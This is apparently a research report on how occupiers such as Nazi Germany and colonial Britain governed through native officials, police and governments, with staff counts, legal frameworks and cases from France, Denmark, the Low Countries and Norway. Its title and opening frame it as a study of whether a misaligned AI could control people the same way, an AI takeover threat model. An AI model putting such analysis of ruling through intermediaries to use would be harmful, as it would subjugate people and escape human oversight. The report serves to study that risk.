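# How occupiers rule through native elites and bureaucracies, and whether an AI could

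## What collaboration and indirect rule mean

In a military occupation, a foreign army controls all or part of a country it has invaded or defeated. Occupiers have often left much of the work of government to the people they conquered. In Western Europe under Nazi Germany, and in Japan under the United States after 1945, ministries, town halls and police stations stayed open, and most of their staff kept working under foreign orders. Historians of the Second World War call much of this behaviour collaboration. Historians of empire call a similar arrangement in colonies indirect rule.

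Occupiers rule this way because they lack staff and local knowledge. An army can win a campaign in six weeks and still not know who owns which farm, how flour reaches the bakeries or whom the villagers listen to. Collecting taxes, distributing food and policing towns take many people who speak the language and know the place, and an occupier still at war needs its own people elsewhere. The native administration already has those people, along with the registers and a population used to obeying it, so an occupier that can direct it needs only a small supervising staff. An intermediary is a native official, politician, police officer, employer or community leader who carries the occupier's orders to the population. This report compares occupiers with AI because a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept, might run into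 a similar shortage of staff and local knowledge if it tried to control people.

### Lugard's emirs

The theory of indirect rule comes from British colonial Africa, mainly Northern Nigeria. Frederick Lugard, the colony's first governor, sent troops against the Muslim cities of Kano and Sokoto in 1903, then offered the defeated emirs their thrones back. According to Country Studies' *Frederick Lugard*, an emir kept his office if he accepted British authority, gave up the slave trade and worked with British officials to modernise his administration.

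Lugard (1926), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, described in detail how the British ruled through emirs. Village heads collected the tax under the supervision of district headmen, who paid it into the emir's treasury. In the larger emirates, half the tax stayed there to pay the emir, his judges and his police, and the other half went to the colonial government. A British Resident advised each emir, who had to follow the advice on general policy but passed it to his headmen as his own order. Lugard observed that to taxpayers the tax looked like one their own ruler had imposed. But the British kept control of the armed forces, the sole right to tax and legislate, and the power to depose an emir for misrule. Lugard was describing a system he had created, so there is reason to doubt his remark that, as far as he knew, no emir had resented these limits.

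Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, counted barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies of the late 1930s. Nigeria had about one for every 56,000 inhabitants. With so few administrators, official doctrine mattered less than one might expect. The French professed direct rule, which Trask (2004), in *England's Indirect Rule in Its African Colonies*, describes as European officials making and administering the rules themselves. Yet Richens argues that French district officers also relied on chiefs, because they had few other means of governing. Falola (2024) agrees that indirect rule was not peculiar to the British, and attributes its form in Nigeria to the strength of the existing governments and to the resistance the British met when they tried to change them radically.

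Indirect rule was partly a choice and partly all that a tiny staff could manage. It also depended on existing local institutions. Where the British found no clear hierarchy, they sometimes appointed a chief, but according to Richens the system worked best in tightly organised states such as the northern emirates. By that standard, a conqueror had far more to rule through in France or the Netherlands in 1940 than in any emirate, since each country had a professional civil service and a police force with files on the population.

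### What the law asked of an occupier

Colonial powers meant to stay, whereas an occupation is legally temporary. The regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907 set the rules for occupation, and the official British text is in the UK Treaty Series' *International Convention Concerning the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1910). Under Article 42, territory is occupied only where the hostile army holds authority and can exercise it. Article 43 requires the occupier to do all it can to restore and maintain public order and safety, while keeping to the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented".

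"Safety" is a mistranslation of the binding French text, which speaks of *l'ordre et la vie publics*, public order and public life. *Legislative Power of the Military Occupant Under Article 43, Hague Regulations*, a 1945 article by Schwenk, an American government lawyer, traced the phrase to an 1874 conference in Brussels, where the Belgian delegate explained "public life" as the ordinary transactions that make up daily existence. On that reading, an occupier's duty goes well beyond preventing riots and includes rents, markets and food prices, the matters an army is least equipped to handle by itself.

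Article 43 applies to the occupier and does not require a judge or a tax inspector to stay in his post. But it gave him a reason to stay, because if his own country's laws remained in force, somebody had to apply them. American practice was already consistent with this reasoning. The foreword to Lemkin (1944), *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, cites a presidential order of 1898, from the war with Spain, that left the ordinary courts to administer existing law. An official who stayed could therefore tell himself, with some justification, that he was serving his own country's law while its government was unable to act.

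Other articles made the official's position more comfortable. The occupier could not force him to swear allegiance (Article 45). If it collected the state's taxes, it had to pay for the administration as the national government had done (Article 48), so even his salary had a legal basis. The regulations also forbade anyone to force him to do certain things, such as supply information about his own country's army or take part in military operations against it.

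The argument was weaker than it looked, because its central phrase, "unless absolutely prevented", had no settled meaning. The phrase was a compromise made at the first Hague conference, in 1899. Some delegates wanted a separate clause to protect existing law against far-reaching changes. Others, including the Belgian representative, feared that any clause allowing changes "if necessary" would concede to invaders a right to legislate. The French delegate proposed the short phrase instead of a separate clause, and the conference accepted it. Schwenk points out that the phrase is meaningless if read literally, because nothing ever absolutely prevents an occupier from respecting the law.

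After the First World War, two Belgian appeal courts disagreed about the purpose of a German decree from August 1918 that voided all purchases of vegetables still in the ground. The court in Liège judged that it was meant to hold down exorbitant prices, while the court in Brussels judged that it was meant to starve the population. A Belgian official who enforced the decree in 1918, before either ruling, would have been protecting consumers according to the Liège court and helping to starve them according to the Brussels court.

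The problem returned on a larger scale in 1940. When the Belgian and Dutch governments fled, the secretaries-general, the top civil servants in their ministries, took charge. Lemkin, a Polish jurist, included some of the laws they issued in his collection of Axis occupation laws. He concluded that Germany ignored the Hague limits and treated whatever was useful to it as law. If he was right, officials who stayed in post because of Article 43 were relying on an undertaking that Germany did not intend to honour.

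### The armistice and the word

The legal position in France was different because the French government signed an agreement. Article 3 of the armistice of 22 June 1940 gave Germany all the rights of an occupying power in the occupied part of the country. It also required the French government to support German regulations there by every means and to carry them out through the French administration. Under the English version in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice*, the government must promptly tell all officials in the occupied territory to comply with the German military commanders and to "cooperate with them in a correct manner", where the French text uses *collaborer* for "cooperate".

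Article 3 of the 1940 armistice went much further than the Hague rules. Article 43 of those rules required an occupier to respect French law, while the armistice required the French government to order its officials to carry out German regulations. A prefect who obeyed a German commander was therefore also obeying his own minister, and no longer had to find his own justification for staying in post.

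It also helped to give "collaboration" its modern sense. Digeser (2021) traces the word's history in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*. Before the war it usually meant working together, most often in literature, science or administration, and was generally a compliment. It was pejorative only on the political left, where Italians of the 1910s and 1920s called socialists who would work with the liberals *collaborazionisti*, and communists denounced "class collaboration" between workers and employers. The armistice used the word in a neutral, administrative sense. In October 1940 Marshal Philippe Pétain, who led the French government at Vichy, announced on the radio that he was entering the path of collaboration, meaning a partnership with Germany that would earn France better treatment. Charles de Gaulle, leading the Free French from London, replied in December that this collaboration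 amounted to using France for the German war. By 1945 the word was an accusation in both French and English.

### Hoffmann's distinctions

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished state collaboration from collaborationism, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. In state collaboration, a government or administration cooperates out of necessity, voluntarily or involuntarily, to keep public order and economic life going, which both occupier and occupied want. Collaborationism is when individuals cooperate because they agree with the occupier's ideology.

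In an invented example, Moreau runs the food office of an occupied district. The German commandant wants to requisition meat and asks for the office's list of every farm and its cattle. If Moreau hands it over because the commandant threatens to take hostages, this is involuntary state collaboration. If he offers it without being threatened, because he thinks requisitions run by his own office will leave more meat for the town than soldiers going from barn to barn, it is voluntary state collaboration. If he offers it because he admires the new order in Europe and wants Germany to win, he is a collaborationist. The commandant gets the same list and takes the same cattle in all three cases.

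A real Moreau would be harder to place. He might hand over the list but leave a fifth of the cattle off it. The historian Werner Rings called this mix of cooperation and resistance tactical collaboration. Or he might begin under threat and, after a year, take some pride in how smoothly the deliveries ran. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, stresses that Hoffmann's line is not clear-cut and that state collaboration and collaborationism influenced each other. Lemmes also defines collaboration more narrowly, as cooperation that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond merely coexisting with the occupier. By that definition, there is a strong case that the Moreau who gave in to save hostages was not a collaborator. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk instead sorted collaboration by its effect, as harmful or useful. His scheme would classify Moreau's conduct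 by whether the town ate better, whatever his reasons.

### Why historians dispute the word

These disputes over labels matter because the label implies a moral judgment. Digeser compares "collaboration" with "murder" and "massacre", words that both describe an act and condemn it. A historian cannot apply such a word without first judging the occupation. Whether Iraqis who worked with the American authorities after the invasion were collaborators depends on what one thinks of the American presence, and archival evidence cannot settle that.

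The word "collaboration" is also vague. Informing on people in hiding clearly counts. It is less clear whether reporting an ordinary crime to a police force under German orders does, or haggling with the commandant for larger rations. Occupiers and resisters both have reason to exploit this vagueness. The occupier presents each small service as innocent, and because the last one did not count as collaboration, a slightly larger one seems not to count either. Resisters broaden the term, sometimes until it covers anyone who is not resisting.

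Some scholars define collaboration narrowly. The historian Philippe Burrin reserves the term for people who sought a political understanding with Germany, and uses "accommodation" for the many who only wanted to get through the war. Others limit it to political decision-makers, or to people who accept public office under the occupier. Digeser objects that such definitions exclude clear cases, such as firms that profited from war contracts. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin instead ask whether a person followed the wrongdoer's plan and contributed to it. Digeser thinks this test would probably count as collaborators the French bureaucrats who took German orders and kept the water and electricity running in Paris, though most Parisians presumably wanted them to keep working.

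Courts did not settle what counted as collaboration either. After the war, Norway tried nearly 4 percent of its population and imprisoned 17,000 people for treason. In South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, 38 cases effectively reached a court. Digeser attributes such differences partly to the new governments' aims and how soon after liberation they punished people, so conviction figures are a poor guide to how many people had collaborated.

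The broad definition of collaboration is the most useful for explaining how a few foreigners govern a large population. It covers any cooperation that helps an occupier to govern, exploit or fight, whatever the motive. Its drawback is that it uses the same word for the water engineer and the volunteer for the Waffen-SS, and Digeser warns that readers tend to hear an accusation even where a writer intends none. But the commandant got his cattle from all three Moreaus, and an account of occupation has to start with his need for them.

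Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of that account. Staff records give the firmest numbers, comparing the occupier's own administrators with the size of the population, but they don't show whether people served willingly or grudgingly. Histories of Vichy France and occupied Japan show what each side asked for and got, in two cases that otherwise have little in common. Comparisons across occupied Europe help separate what was peculiar to one country from what was general, but no two countries differed only in how Germany ran them. The demarcation line that split France in 1940 comes closer to an experiment, provided that the places on either side were alike beforehand. Evidence on individuals helps explain motives, which administrative records mostly omit, and theories of delegation state when an intermediary should be worth having. No AI has run an occupation that could be studied,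 but there is recent evidence of how people respond when an AI system asks them for something. Applying that evidence to anything like occupied Europe requires an argument by analogy.

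## How many Germans governed occupied Western Europe

Germany began its occupation of northern and western France with about 1,500 administrators for more than 20 million people, or roughly one for every 13,000. The figure comes from Radtke-Delacor's *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich*, a study of the German and French officials who ran the French war economy. By the summer of 1944 German troops had occupied all of France, but the military administration had shrunk to 1,180 officials. In Denmark, Germany had 89 officials for 3.8 million people, or one for every 43,000. That ratio is not far from the one for every 56,000 that Richens counted in colonial Nigeria.

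The German staff in the Netherlands was much larger, with 1,596 officials in 1941 and 2,000 a year later, according to Mazur (1997), *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden*, a thesis that draws together the standard works on France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Police numbers come from *General Introduction Part II*, a comparative history by the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), and cover the German forces available in 1942, when the mass deportations of Jews began.

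| Country and date | German staff | Population | Inhabitants per German | Source for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1941 | 89 officials | 3.8 million | 43,000 | Radtke-Delacor |
| All France, summer 1944 | 1,180 officials | about 40 million | 34,000 | Radtke-Delacor |
| Occupied zone of France, early in the occupation | about 1,500 officials | 20 to 23 million | 13,000 to 15,000 | Radtke-Delacor |
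| Netherlands, 1941 | 1,596 officials | about 9 million | 5,600 | Mazur |
| Netherlands, 1942 | 2,000 officials | about 9 million | 4,500 | Mazur |
| Belgium, 1942 | 1,800 police | about 8.3 million | 4,600 | EHRI |
| Occupied zone of France, 1942 | 7,400 police | 20 to 23 million | 2,700 to 3,100 | EHRI |
| Netherlands, 1942 | 4,700 police | about 9 million | 1,900 | EHRI |

The populations for the Netherlands, Belgium and the whole of France are round figures, so the ratios based on them are approximate. Radtke-Delacor adds that only Denmark had fewer German officials relative to its population than France, which means that Belgium and Norway had proportionately more.

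About a third of the officials in France worked at the military commander's headquarters in Paris, the Hotel Majestic. That left some 1,000 for everywhere else. Mazur counts more than 40 field commands in most years and, before the cuts of 1942, 142 smaller district commands. On average, each office had five or six administrators, and some of the least important district commands had only soldiers. The administrators were unusually senior. In 1944 half of them held the higher civil-service grades, which Radtke-Delacor attributes to their job of overseeing experienced French officials. About a third had come from business organisations, private firms or the professions rather than careers in administration.

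The German police relied even more heavily on their French counterparts. The 7,400 Germans, who also had to fight the resistance, worked beside about 100,000 French policemen, or 13 to 14 for each German. About 30,000 of the French policemen were in the Paris region. In the Paris round-up of July 1942, French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews, using names and addresses from French files. The German police could hardly have found enough men for this operation, let alone compiled the lists.

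The Dutch figures are high because Germany wanted more from the Netherlands than from France or Belgium. According to Mazur, the military administrations in France and Belgium mainly wanted public order, industrial output and a secure coast. Hitler also wanted to convert the Dutch, whom he considered Germanic, to Nazism so that they would one day accept annexation. An occupier can get order and industrial output through existing ministries, but to change a nation's politics it has to bring in people who believe in the change, and the Dutch civil service had few of them.

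### Werner Best's supervisory administration

The German army deliberately kept its staff in France small. It designed its administration there as an *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration, to leave the native administration largely intact, supervise its work and intervene only in emergencies. Werner Best, the method's leading theorist, ran the administration department of the military commander's staff in Paris. He was an SS officer who had been deputy to Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Reich's security police, until June 1940. His maxim was to achieve every necessary purpose with the least possible supervision.

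Working through French officials saved staff, and German planners also hoped that the French would accept German regulations more readily if they came from those officials. Lugard had noticed the same effect when Nigerian taxpayers mistook a British tax for their emir's. The armistice also left the French government in charge of administration throughout the country, so a measure Germany obtained from a French ministry could take effect even in the unoccupied zone, where the German military commander had no authority.

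The count of 89 officials in Denmark comes from a memorandum Best wrote for the army high command in September 1941, which compared the supervisory administrations in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and the Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia (the occupied Czech lands). Best had a reason to favour low numbers, because he was promoting the method as a model for governing Europe after a German victory and called the occupation of France an experiment towards that end. But the French figure for 1944 is just as low, and it comes from a separate source, the military administration's closing report of March 1945.

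Best's light touch was tactical. His programme outwardly observed the Hague rule that an occupier should respect existing law, yet he wrote in a 1942 article that destroying or displacing a foreign people did not contradict the laws of life, provided it was done completely. When the armed forces high command referred to the Hague rules by name in its draft of the 1940 armistice, Hitler replaced the reference with the vaguer "rights of the occupying power". Both facts support Lemkin's judgment that Germany did not consider itself bound by the rules. Germany also limited itself to supervision only where it expected to need the local administration. In Poland, EHRI notes, it pushed the native authorities aside and ruled by terror.

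Practice did not match the theory everywhere, either. Mazur finds a more or less pure supervisory administration only in Denmark. In the other countries, the Germans mostly supervised at the local and regional levels but governed more directly at the national level, most of all in the Netherlands. Even in France, they left officials alone only in routine business and closely watched the ministries, the economy and the police.

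### How an order reached a French village

A hypothetical order shows how the offices worked together. Suppose that in early 1941 the military commander in Paris wants a register of every working horse in the occupied zone. Only he may issue decrees there, so his administrative staff drafts one for him to sign. He also uses his authority under Article 3 of the armistice to instruct the French ministry of agriculture to support the decree, so that lower-ranking French officials will receive the same instructions from their own superiors.

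The decree goes first to the chiefs of the military districts, the large regions into which the army has divided the zone. The chiefs have no French counterparts and mainly pass papers on. Below them, the German offices match the French ones. Each field commander is responsible for one département and deals with its prefect, the official who represents the French government there. He gives the prefect the decree and a deadline. The prefect knows that the field commander also presides over the military court that punishes breaches of German decrees.

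The prefect now writes to the mayors in his own name. In each arrondissement, a subdivision of the département, a German district commander checks that the local authorities are doing what the field commander asked. The mayor puts up a notice at the town hall, and his secretary, who has known the farms for twenty years, draws up the list. When one farmer fails to appear, a French gendarme cycles out to see him. The list goes back through the prefecture to the field commander. The Germans have written a decree and some letters, and the farmer may not have met a German.

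The people who compiled the list could also slow it down, lose it or leave horses off it, and the district commander was the German most likely to notice. Germany cut the number of district commands from 142 to 86 in 1942 and abolished the rest in 1943, replacing some with branch offices of the field commands. Mazur, following the historian Hans Umbreit, writes that the closures allowed French officials to deviate more and more from German instructions. Germany was also losing the war by then, which gave officials another reason to stop cooperating, so the closures probably account for only part of the change. Still, the change suggests that 1,500 was close to the minimum. An occupier can supervise native officials with few people, but if those people leave, the officials may stop doing what the occupier wants.

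### Denmark and the end of cooperation

In Denmark, Germany left even the top of the state in place. After the invasion of April 1940, the king stayed in Copenhagen, the cabinet and parliament kept working, and Germany dealt with them through its diplomatic mission. A Nuremberg prosecutor, in a speech published with Harvard Law School's trial records, pointed out that the Germans set up no formal occupation authority but still made sweeping demands, more or less discreetly. Because Germany could negotiate with Danish ministers, it needed no commissioners to oversee their departments, so 89 officials could be enough.

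Jensen and Jensen (2003), in *Denmark and the Holocaust*, note that Danes still disagree about whether to call their government's policy cooperation, negotiation or collaboration. That policy gave Denmark more self-government than any other occupied country in the West, but it also made the whole system depend on the cabinet, which could refuse to cooperate.

The arrangement in Denmark broke down in August 1943. Sabotage had been growing, and that month strikes spread through the provincial towns. On 28 August Germany demanded that the government declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The cabinet refused. The next day the German army imposed martial law and disarmed the Danish forces, the Danish navy sank many of its own ships to keep the Germans from taking them, and the cabinet stopped governing. Werner Best, the German representative in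 Copenhagen since the autumn of 1942, was in charge when this happened, although Denmark was the country that came closest to his theory.

After the ministers left, the permanent heads of the Danish ministries kept running their departments, which gave Denmark roughly the arrangement that Belgium and the Netherlands had had since 1940. Germany came to rely much more on its own force. According to the Nuremberg records at Harvard Law School, the German police became the main instrument of control in the later part of the occupation. The count of 89 describes Denmark in 1941, when a Danish government was doing most of the occupier's governing, so it does not represent the whole occupation.

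### The secretaries-general in Belgium and the Netherlands

Before leaving for London, the Belgian and Dutch ministers gave their secretaries-general, the top civil servants, similar instructions to stay at their posts and work with the occupier. Mazur records that the Dutch secretaries-general were not to act against Dutch interests or serve under a government that included Dutch Nazis. The Belgians had a stronger legal position. At the start of the invasion, their parliament had authorised the government to make laws if parliament could not meet. Once the ministers had gone, the secretaries-general took over that power and formed a kind of cabinet.

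The German general in Brussels, Alexander von Falkenhausen, and his chief administrator, Eggert Reeder, tried to keep this Belgian cabinet alive. They could have issued decrees themselves but preferred to have the secretaries-general do it, because Belgian officials and citizens were more likely to obey. They therefore had to avoid demands so extreme that the secretaries-general would resign. The secretaries-general also had reason to fear the military administration's failure, because they knew, as Reeder did, that Heinrich Himmler's SS was ready to take over its work.

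Reeder gradually changed the cabinet's membership. He often retired all officials above a certain age, which removed opponents without openly dismissing them for political reasons. He chose most of the replacements together with the secretaries-general but pushed hard for his own candidates, and early on he put collaborationists in charge of the economics and interior ministries. By the end of the occupation only three of the original eleven secretaries-general were still in office, though the title remained the same.

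The most serious crisis came in the spring of 1942, when a high Belgian court ruled that the laws issued by the secretaries-general were illegitimate. The military administration answered that Belgian courts had no right to decide this. If either side had persisted, Germany would have lost either a working court system or the ability to legislate through Belgians. Under the resulting compromise, future laws would be valid if the secretaries-general agreed on them unanimously. This gave the more cautious members a veto over the collaborationists and gave Germany laws that the courts would apply. The secretaries-general still withheld official consent from the deportation of Jews and the conscription of workers, but the Germans went ahead anyway, drawing in lower officials and, in Antwerp, forcing the city police to help.

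The Dutch secretaries-general faced a denser and more ideological German administration than their Belgian counterparts did. The Reich commissioner, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi, answered directly to Hitler. His four commissioners-general, including the SS police chief Hanns Albin Rauter, supervised the Dutch ministries through matching offices. Local delegates watched the town halls and reported on public opinion. The Germans bargained less with the Dutch secretaries-general than Reeder did with the Belgians, and had less need to.

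Public opposition also came sooner. In February 1941 German police openly and brutally seized more than 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam. A protest strike brought the city and its surroundings to a halt for two days, until German police troops broke it. EHRI reports that over the following months most of the top civil servants who dealt directly with the Germans resigned or lost their posts, though not explicitly over the persecution of the Jews, and that Seyss-Inquart replaced them with pro-German figures. In March 1942 Rauter told Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general for the interior and one of the last prewar secretaries-general still in office, that Jewish affairs no longer concerned the Dutch civil service. Frederiks protested privately and stayed in his post.

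Joods Monument's *Civil administration*, an entry in an online memorial to the Dutch victims of the Holocaust, gives a different impression. It says that Nazi sympathisers took over from only a few senior officials, but that more than 300 mayors, police commissioners, public prosecutors and others in essential posts were replaced. The two accounts may partly describe different groups, since EHRI is referring to the small circle of men who dealt with the Germans face to face. EHRI is the better source on that circle because it follows the careers in more detail, whereas the memorial's short entry wrongly says the Netherlands was the only occupied country under civilian rule. The 300 local replacements matter at least as much, because mayors and police chiefs carried out the orders for arrests and deliveries.

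The Dutch police were a particular difficulty. Rauter reorganised the force in 1941 and 1942 so that in practice it answered to him alone. In September 1942 he used ordinary policemen to arrest Jews in their homes during the evening curfew. Within a few weeks, so many policemen had become reluctant that the Germans gave the work to special units of Dutch Nazis. By controlling the chain of command, Rauter had got several weeks of cooperation with the arrests. After that he needed men who shared his aims, and there were far fewer of them.

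### Norway's commissioner and Quisling

Norway also had a Reich commissioner, Josef Terboven. Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small Norwegian fascist party, declared himself head of government on the day of the invasion in April 1940. Hardly anyone would follow him, and the Germans dropped him within a week. They then tried to work with an administrative council of respected Norwegians. In September 1940 Terboven abolished the council and put most of the ministries under members of Quisling's party, and in February 1942 he made Quisling minister-president. Lemkin classed Quisling's government as a puppet regime, along with those of Slovakia and Croatia.

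When an occupier ruled through a prefect or a secretary-general, it gained the obedience that people already gave to his office. Quisling instead brought his party, which most Norwegians despised, and his first large project showed how little they would do for him. In February 1942 he decreed that every teacher must join a new party-run organisation and that children must join a Nazi youth movement. Most teachers sent letters refusing to join. The government closed the schools for a month, and police arrested about 1,000 teachers and shipped several hundred of them to forced labour in Kirkenes, in the Arctic north. Most of the others still refused to join. Quisling gave up the plan, and the surviving prisoners were home by the end of the year.

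Terboven and Quisling had ministers, police and an army of occupation on their side, but they lost because they could not replace thousands of teachers. The circumstances favoured refusal. The teachers all received the same demand at the same time, which made it easy to act together, and closing a school did less harm to the German war effort than closing a power station or railway would have done. Terboven might have used much more force to keep trains running. Still, the Norwegian case shows that an occupier who takes over the top of an administration does not necessarily gain the cooperation of the people below.

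### What the counts leave out

The table counts only administrators and police, and Germany had many other people in these countries. In France the armed forces ran their own armaments offices, independent of the military commander. A separate German delegation in Wiesbaden negotiated over the economy of the unoccupied zone and the colonies, and from 1942 another agency recruited French workers for Germany. Propaganda officers and the embassy took instructions from Berlin. Jacques Benoist-Méchin, a member of the Vichy government, joked that Germany had turned from a federation of states into a federation of administrations. The number of offices outside the commander's control grew throughout the occupation.

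The administration's staff fell from 1,500 officials to 1,180 while its territory grew by about two thirds, partly because some officials left for the east from late 1941 and were not replaced. But the administration also lost work to other agencies, above all in June 1942, when it handed control of the police to an SS commander, Karl Oberg. The people who did that work no longer appear in its staff total, so the fall does not by itself show that the method had become more efficient. Competition between the agencies also hurt the Germans, because French officials could play one against another.

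Garrisons are harder to count. A figure of 40,000 German soldiers in France in the spring of 1942 is often cited to show how few the occupation needed. In *Were there really only 40,000 German troops in France in Spring 1942?*, Guttridge (2021) asked a forum of military-history enthusiasts whether the figure was right. One of them traced it to the historian Robert Paxton, who had counted 40,340 men in March 1942 by including only the guard battalions, whose soldiers were 48 years old on average. Another estimated that the combat divisions alone had 249,000 men that May. The occupied zone had 23 million people, so Paxton's count gives one soldier for every 570 inhabitants, and the estimate for the combat divisions gives one for every 92.

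The larger number is an amateur estimate, made by multiplying the number of divisions by an assumed strength, and its author conceded that assuming smaller divisions would cut his total for 1941 by a fifth. The two figures differ because Paxton counted the troops whose job was to hold the country, while his critics wanted to add those guarding the coast against invasion or recovering from the Russian front. Paxton's choice is reasonable for the daily work of government. But 40,000 is too low as a measure of the force behind the administration, because a mayor thinking of refusing an order would have taken the division in the nearby barracks into account, whatever its official purpose. Neither figure includes the navy or the air force.

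Staff lists would also leave out most of the paid agents and people who denounced their neighbours, who gave the Germans a great deal of information. A police force of 7,400 can watch a country far more closely with many informers than without them.

The administrators could also call on military courts and firing squads. The historian Thiery cites estimates that German military courts sent about 3,000 civilians to their deaths in France during the occupation. In the two northern départements under the Lille command, these courts had condemned more than three quarters of the people the Germans shot. The army also shot hostages in reprisal for attacks on its men. Poulhès, in *Executions of hostages in France in the first half of 1942*, counts 251 between January and May of that year, mainly communists and Jews. The army spread these executions across the occupied zone, and Poulhès suggests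 that its commanders were trying to balance two conflicting aims, a strong effect in many places and a relatively low total.

Much of the threat came from outside the occupied district. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the old centre of Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next unless the Dutch surrendered at once, which their army did. The officials who stayed in their posts the following week had seen the force Germany could bring in from elsewhere if they defied the few Germans in town.

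## Vichy France as a governing partner

Unlike the Belgian and Dutch governments, the French government stayed in the country and governed from Vichy after the armistice. Germany therefore had a partner in France that could pass laws, refuse requests and make offers of its own, and the two governments bargained for four years over what France would supply and on what terms.

### What each side held in 1940

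Germany still had to defeat Britain. It wanted order and supplies from France, and it wanted the French navy and colonies, which the German army could not reach, to stay out of the war. Pétain's ministers expected Britain to lose soon. They hoped to enter the peace talks with a working state and to get French prisoners of war home in the meantime.

Under the armistice, France kept a government, an unoccupied zone in the south, an army of 100,000 men, most of its empire and a disarmed fleet. Germany occupied three fifths of the country. It also kept more than half of its two million French prisoners of war, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006). In September 1941 Germany still held 952,000 of them and used them as forced labour. It also decided which people and goods could cross the demarcation line between the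 two zones.

Vichy could use its administration as leverage more easily than its fleet or empire, because Germany needed the administration's help every day and Vichy could grant or withhold it a little at a time. The fleet and the empire mattered to Germany because they might go over to Britain, but if Vichy had let that happen, German troops could have marched into the south within days.

Admiral François Darlan, who headed the government in 1941, first sought a larger bargain with Germany. Seibel (2010), in *Macht und Moral*, a study of the persecution of Jews in occupied France, writes that Darlan was ready to support whichever side looked likelier to win. In May 1941 he met Hitler, and their officials negotiated the Paris Protocols, which offered Germany military facilities in North Africa. In return, France would get lower occupation costs, a faster release of prisoners and easier traffic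 across the demarcation line. But Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union and thought victory there would make French help unnecessary. In July Darlan proposed replacing the armistice with normal diplomatic relations, and the German foreign minister did not answer. By then Darlan had let the German air force use airfields in French-ruled Syria, and British and Free French troops had captured the territory.

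Pierre Laval, who replaced Darlan in April 1942, was less ambitious. He professed general loyalty to Germany and then haggled over specifics. By then the two governments had been arguing about money for almost two years.

### Paying for the occupation

Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for the occupation, far more than its troops there cost. It also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half, so the bill came to 400 million francs a day. The French negotiators reported that Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, assured them that Germany would spend the money in France, but added that "with that money the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France".

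| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These figures, which Occhino and colleagues took from earlier economic histories, include goods that Germany bought on credit through a trade account. They are in each year's francs and total about 860 billion. After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 479 billion francs, or 111 percent of France's 1939 output. Both the total and the yearly shares are probably somewhat too high, because official prices understate wartime inflation and official output leaves out the black market. The burden was still enormous. By comparison, Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 percent of a year's output over eight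 years, and Germany borrowed more abroad in that time than it paid.

Vichy decided how to raise the money, and its finance ministers called their method the *politique de circuit*. Arnoult, a French finance inspector, later remarked that the Germans had always paid correctly, with money they had stolen from the French. For example, a German purchasing officer might buy lorries from a French factory with francs that the Banque de France had credited to the German account. The factory would deposit the francs in its bank, the bank would buy government bonds, and the treasury would use the proceeds to repay the Banque de France, completing the circuit. The Germans would have the lorries, and a French depositor would have a claim on the French state.

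The method worked only if people saved the money instead of spending it. The government therefore froze wages and prices, rationed goods, limited dividends and capped the daily rise of share prices, which left savers with few alternatives to government bonds. Short-term government bonds grew from a third of banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 percent by the end of 1943. Even so, the state had to print about a third of what it spent. By 1944 official prices had risen by about 150 percent and wages by only 60 percent.

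A different government might have let inflation run, so that the francs France paid Germany each day bought less. Pierre Cathala, finance minister from 1942, considered this but decided it would ruin bondholders and discredit the state. Bondholders were among the conservative voters Vichy least wanted to lose. His predecessor, Yves Bouthillier, believed that an accommodating French government would be easier on the country than direct German administration, and that a sound currency would earn France a place in the new Europe. Inflation would probably have gained France only a little time, since Germany could raise the daily charge whenever it liked.

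France did win one concession. The Germans at first could not spend the money as fast as it came in. In May 1941, after French protests and an offer of French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan companies, they cut the occupation charge to 300 million francs a day. In December 1942 they raised it to 500 million.

The Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule* (2008), which summarises a later article by the same three economists, goes further, reporting that Vichy voluntarily handed over far more than the armistice required. Germany dictated the daily charge over French objections, so "voluntarily" is too strong there. The word better describes the effort French officials put into collecting the money. The economists concluded that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". To take that much by force, Germany would have needed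 its own tax inspectors and bond salesmen in every French town.

### Vichy's own anti-Jewish laws

Pétain's government also had its own programme, the National Revolution, which aimed to restore Catholic and patriotic values and rid public life of communists, Freemasons, foreigners and Jews. In October 1940 it issued a Statute on the Jews that barred them from public office, teaching and the press. EHRI treats the statute as French policy rather than a German measure that Vichy passed on. The law applied in both zones, to French and foreign Jews alike, and a second statute extended it in June 1941. In March 1941 the government set up a commissariat for Jewish affairs, partly so that the proceeds of confiscated Jewish businesses would go to France rather than Germany.

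Another law of October 1940 let the authorities intern foreign Jews. By the end of the year, Vichy held about 20,000 people in camps in the south, according to a German diplomat's report that Seibel reproduces. Conditions in the camps were very poor. When Germany began to organise deportations in 1942, Vichy already had thousands of prisoners it wanted to get rid of, in a part of France where Germany had no police.

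### The police agreement of 1942

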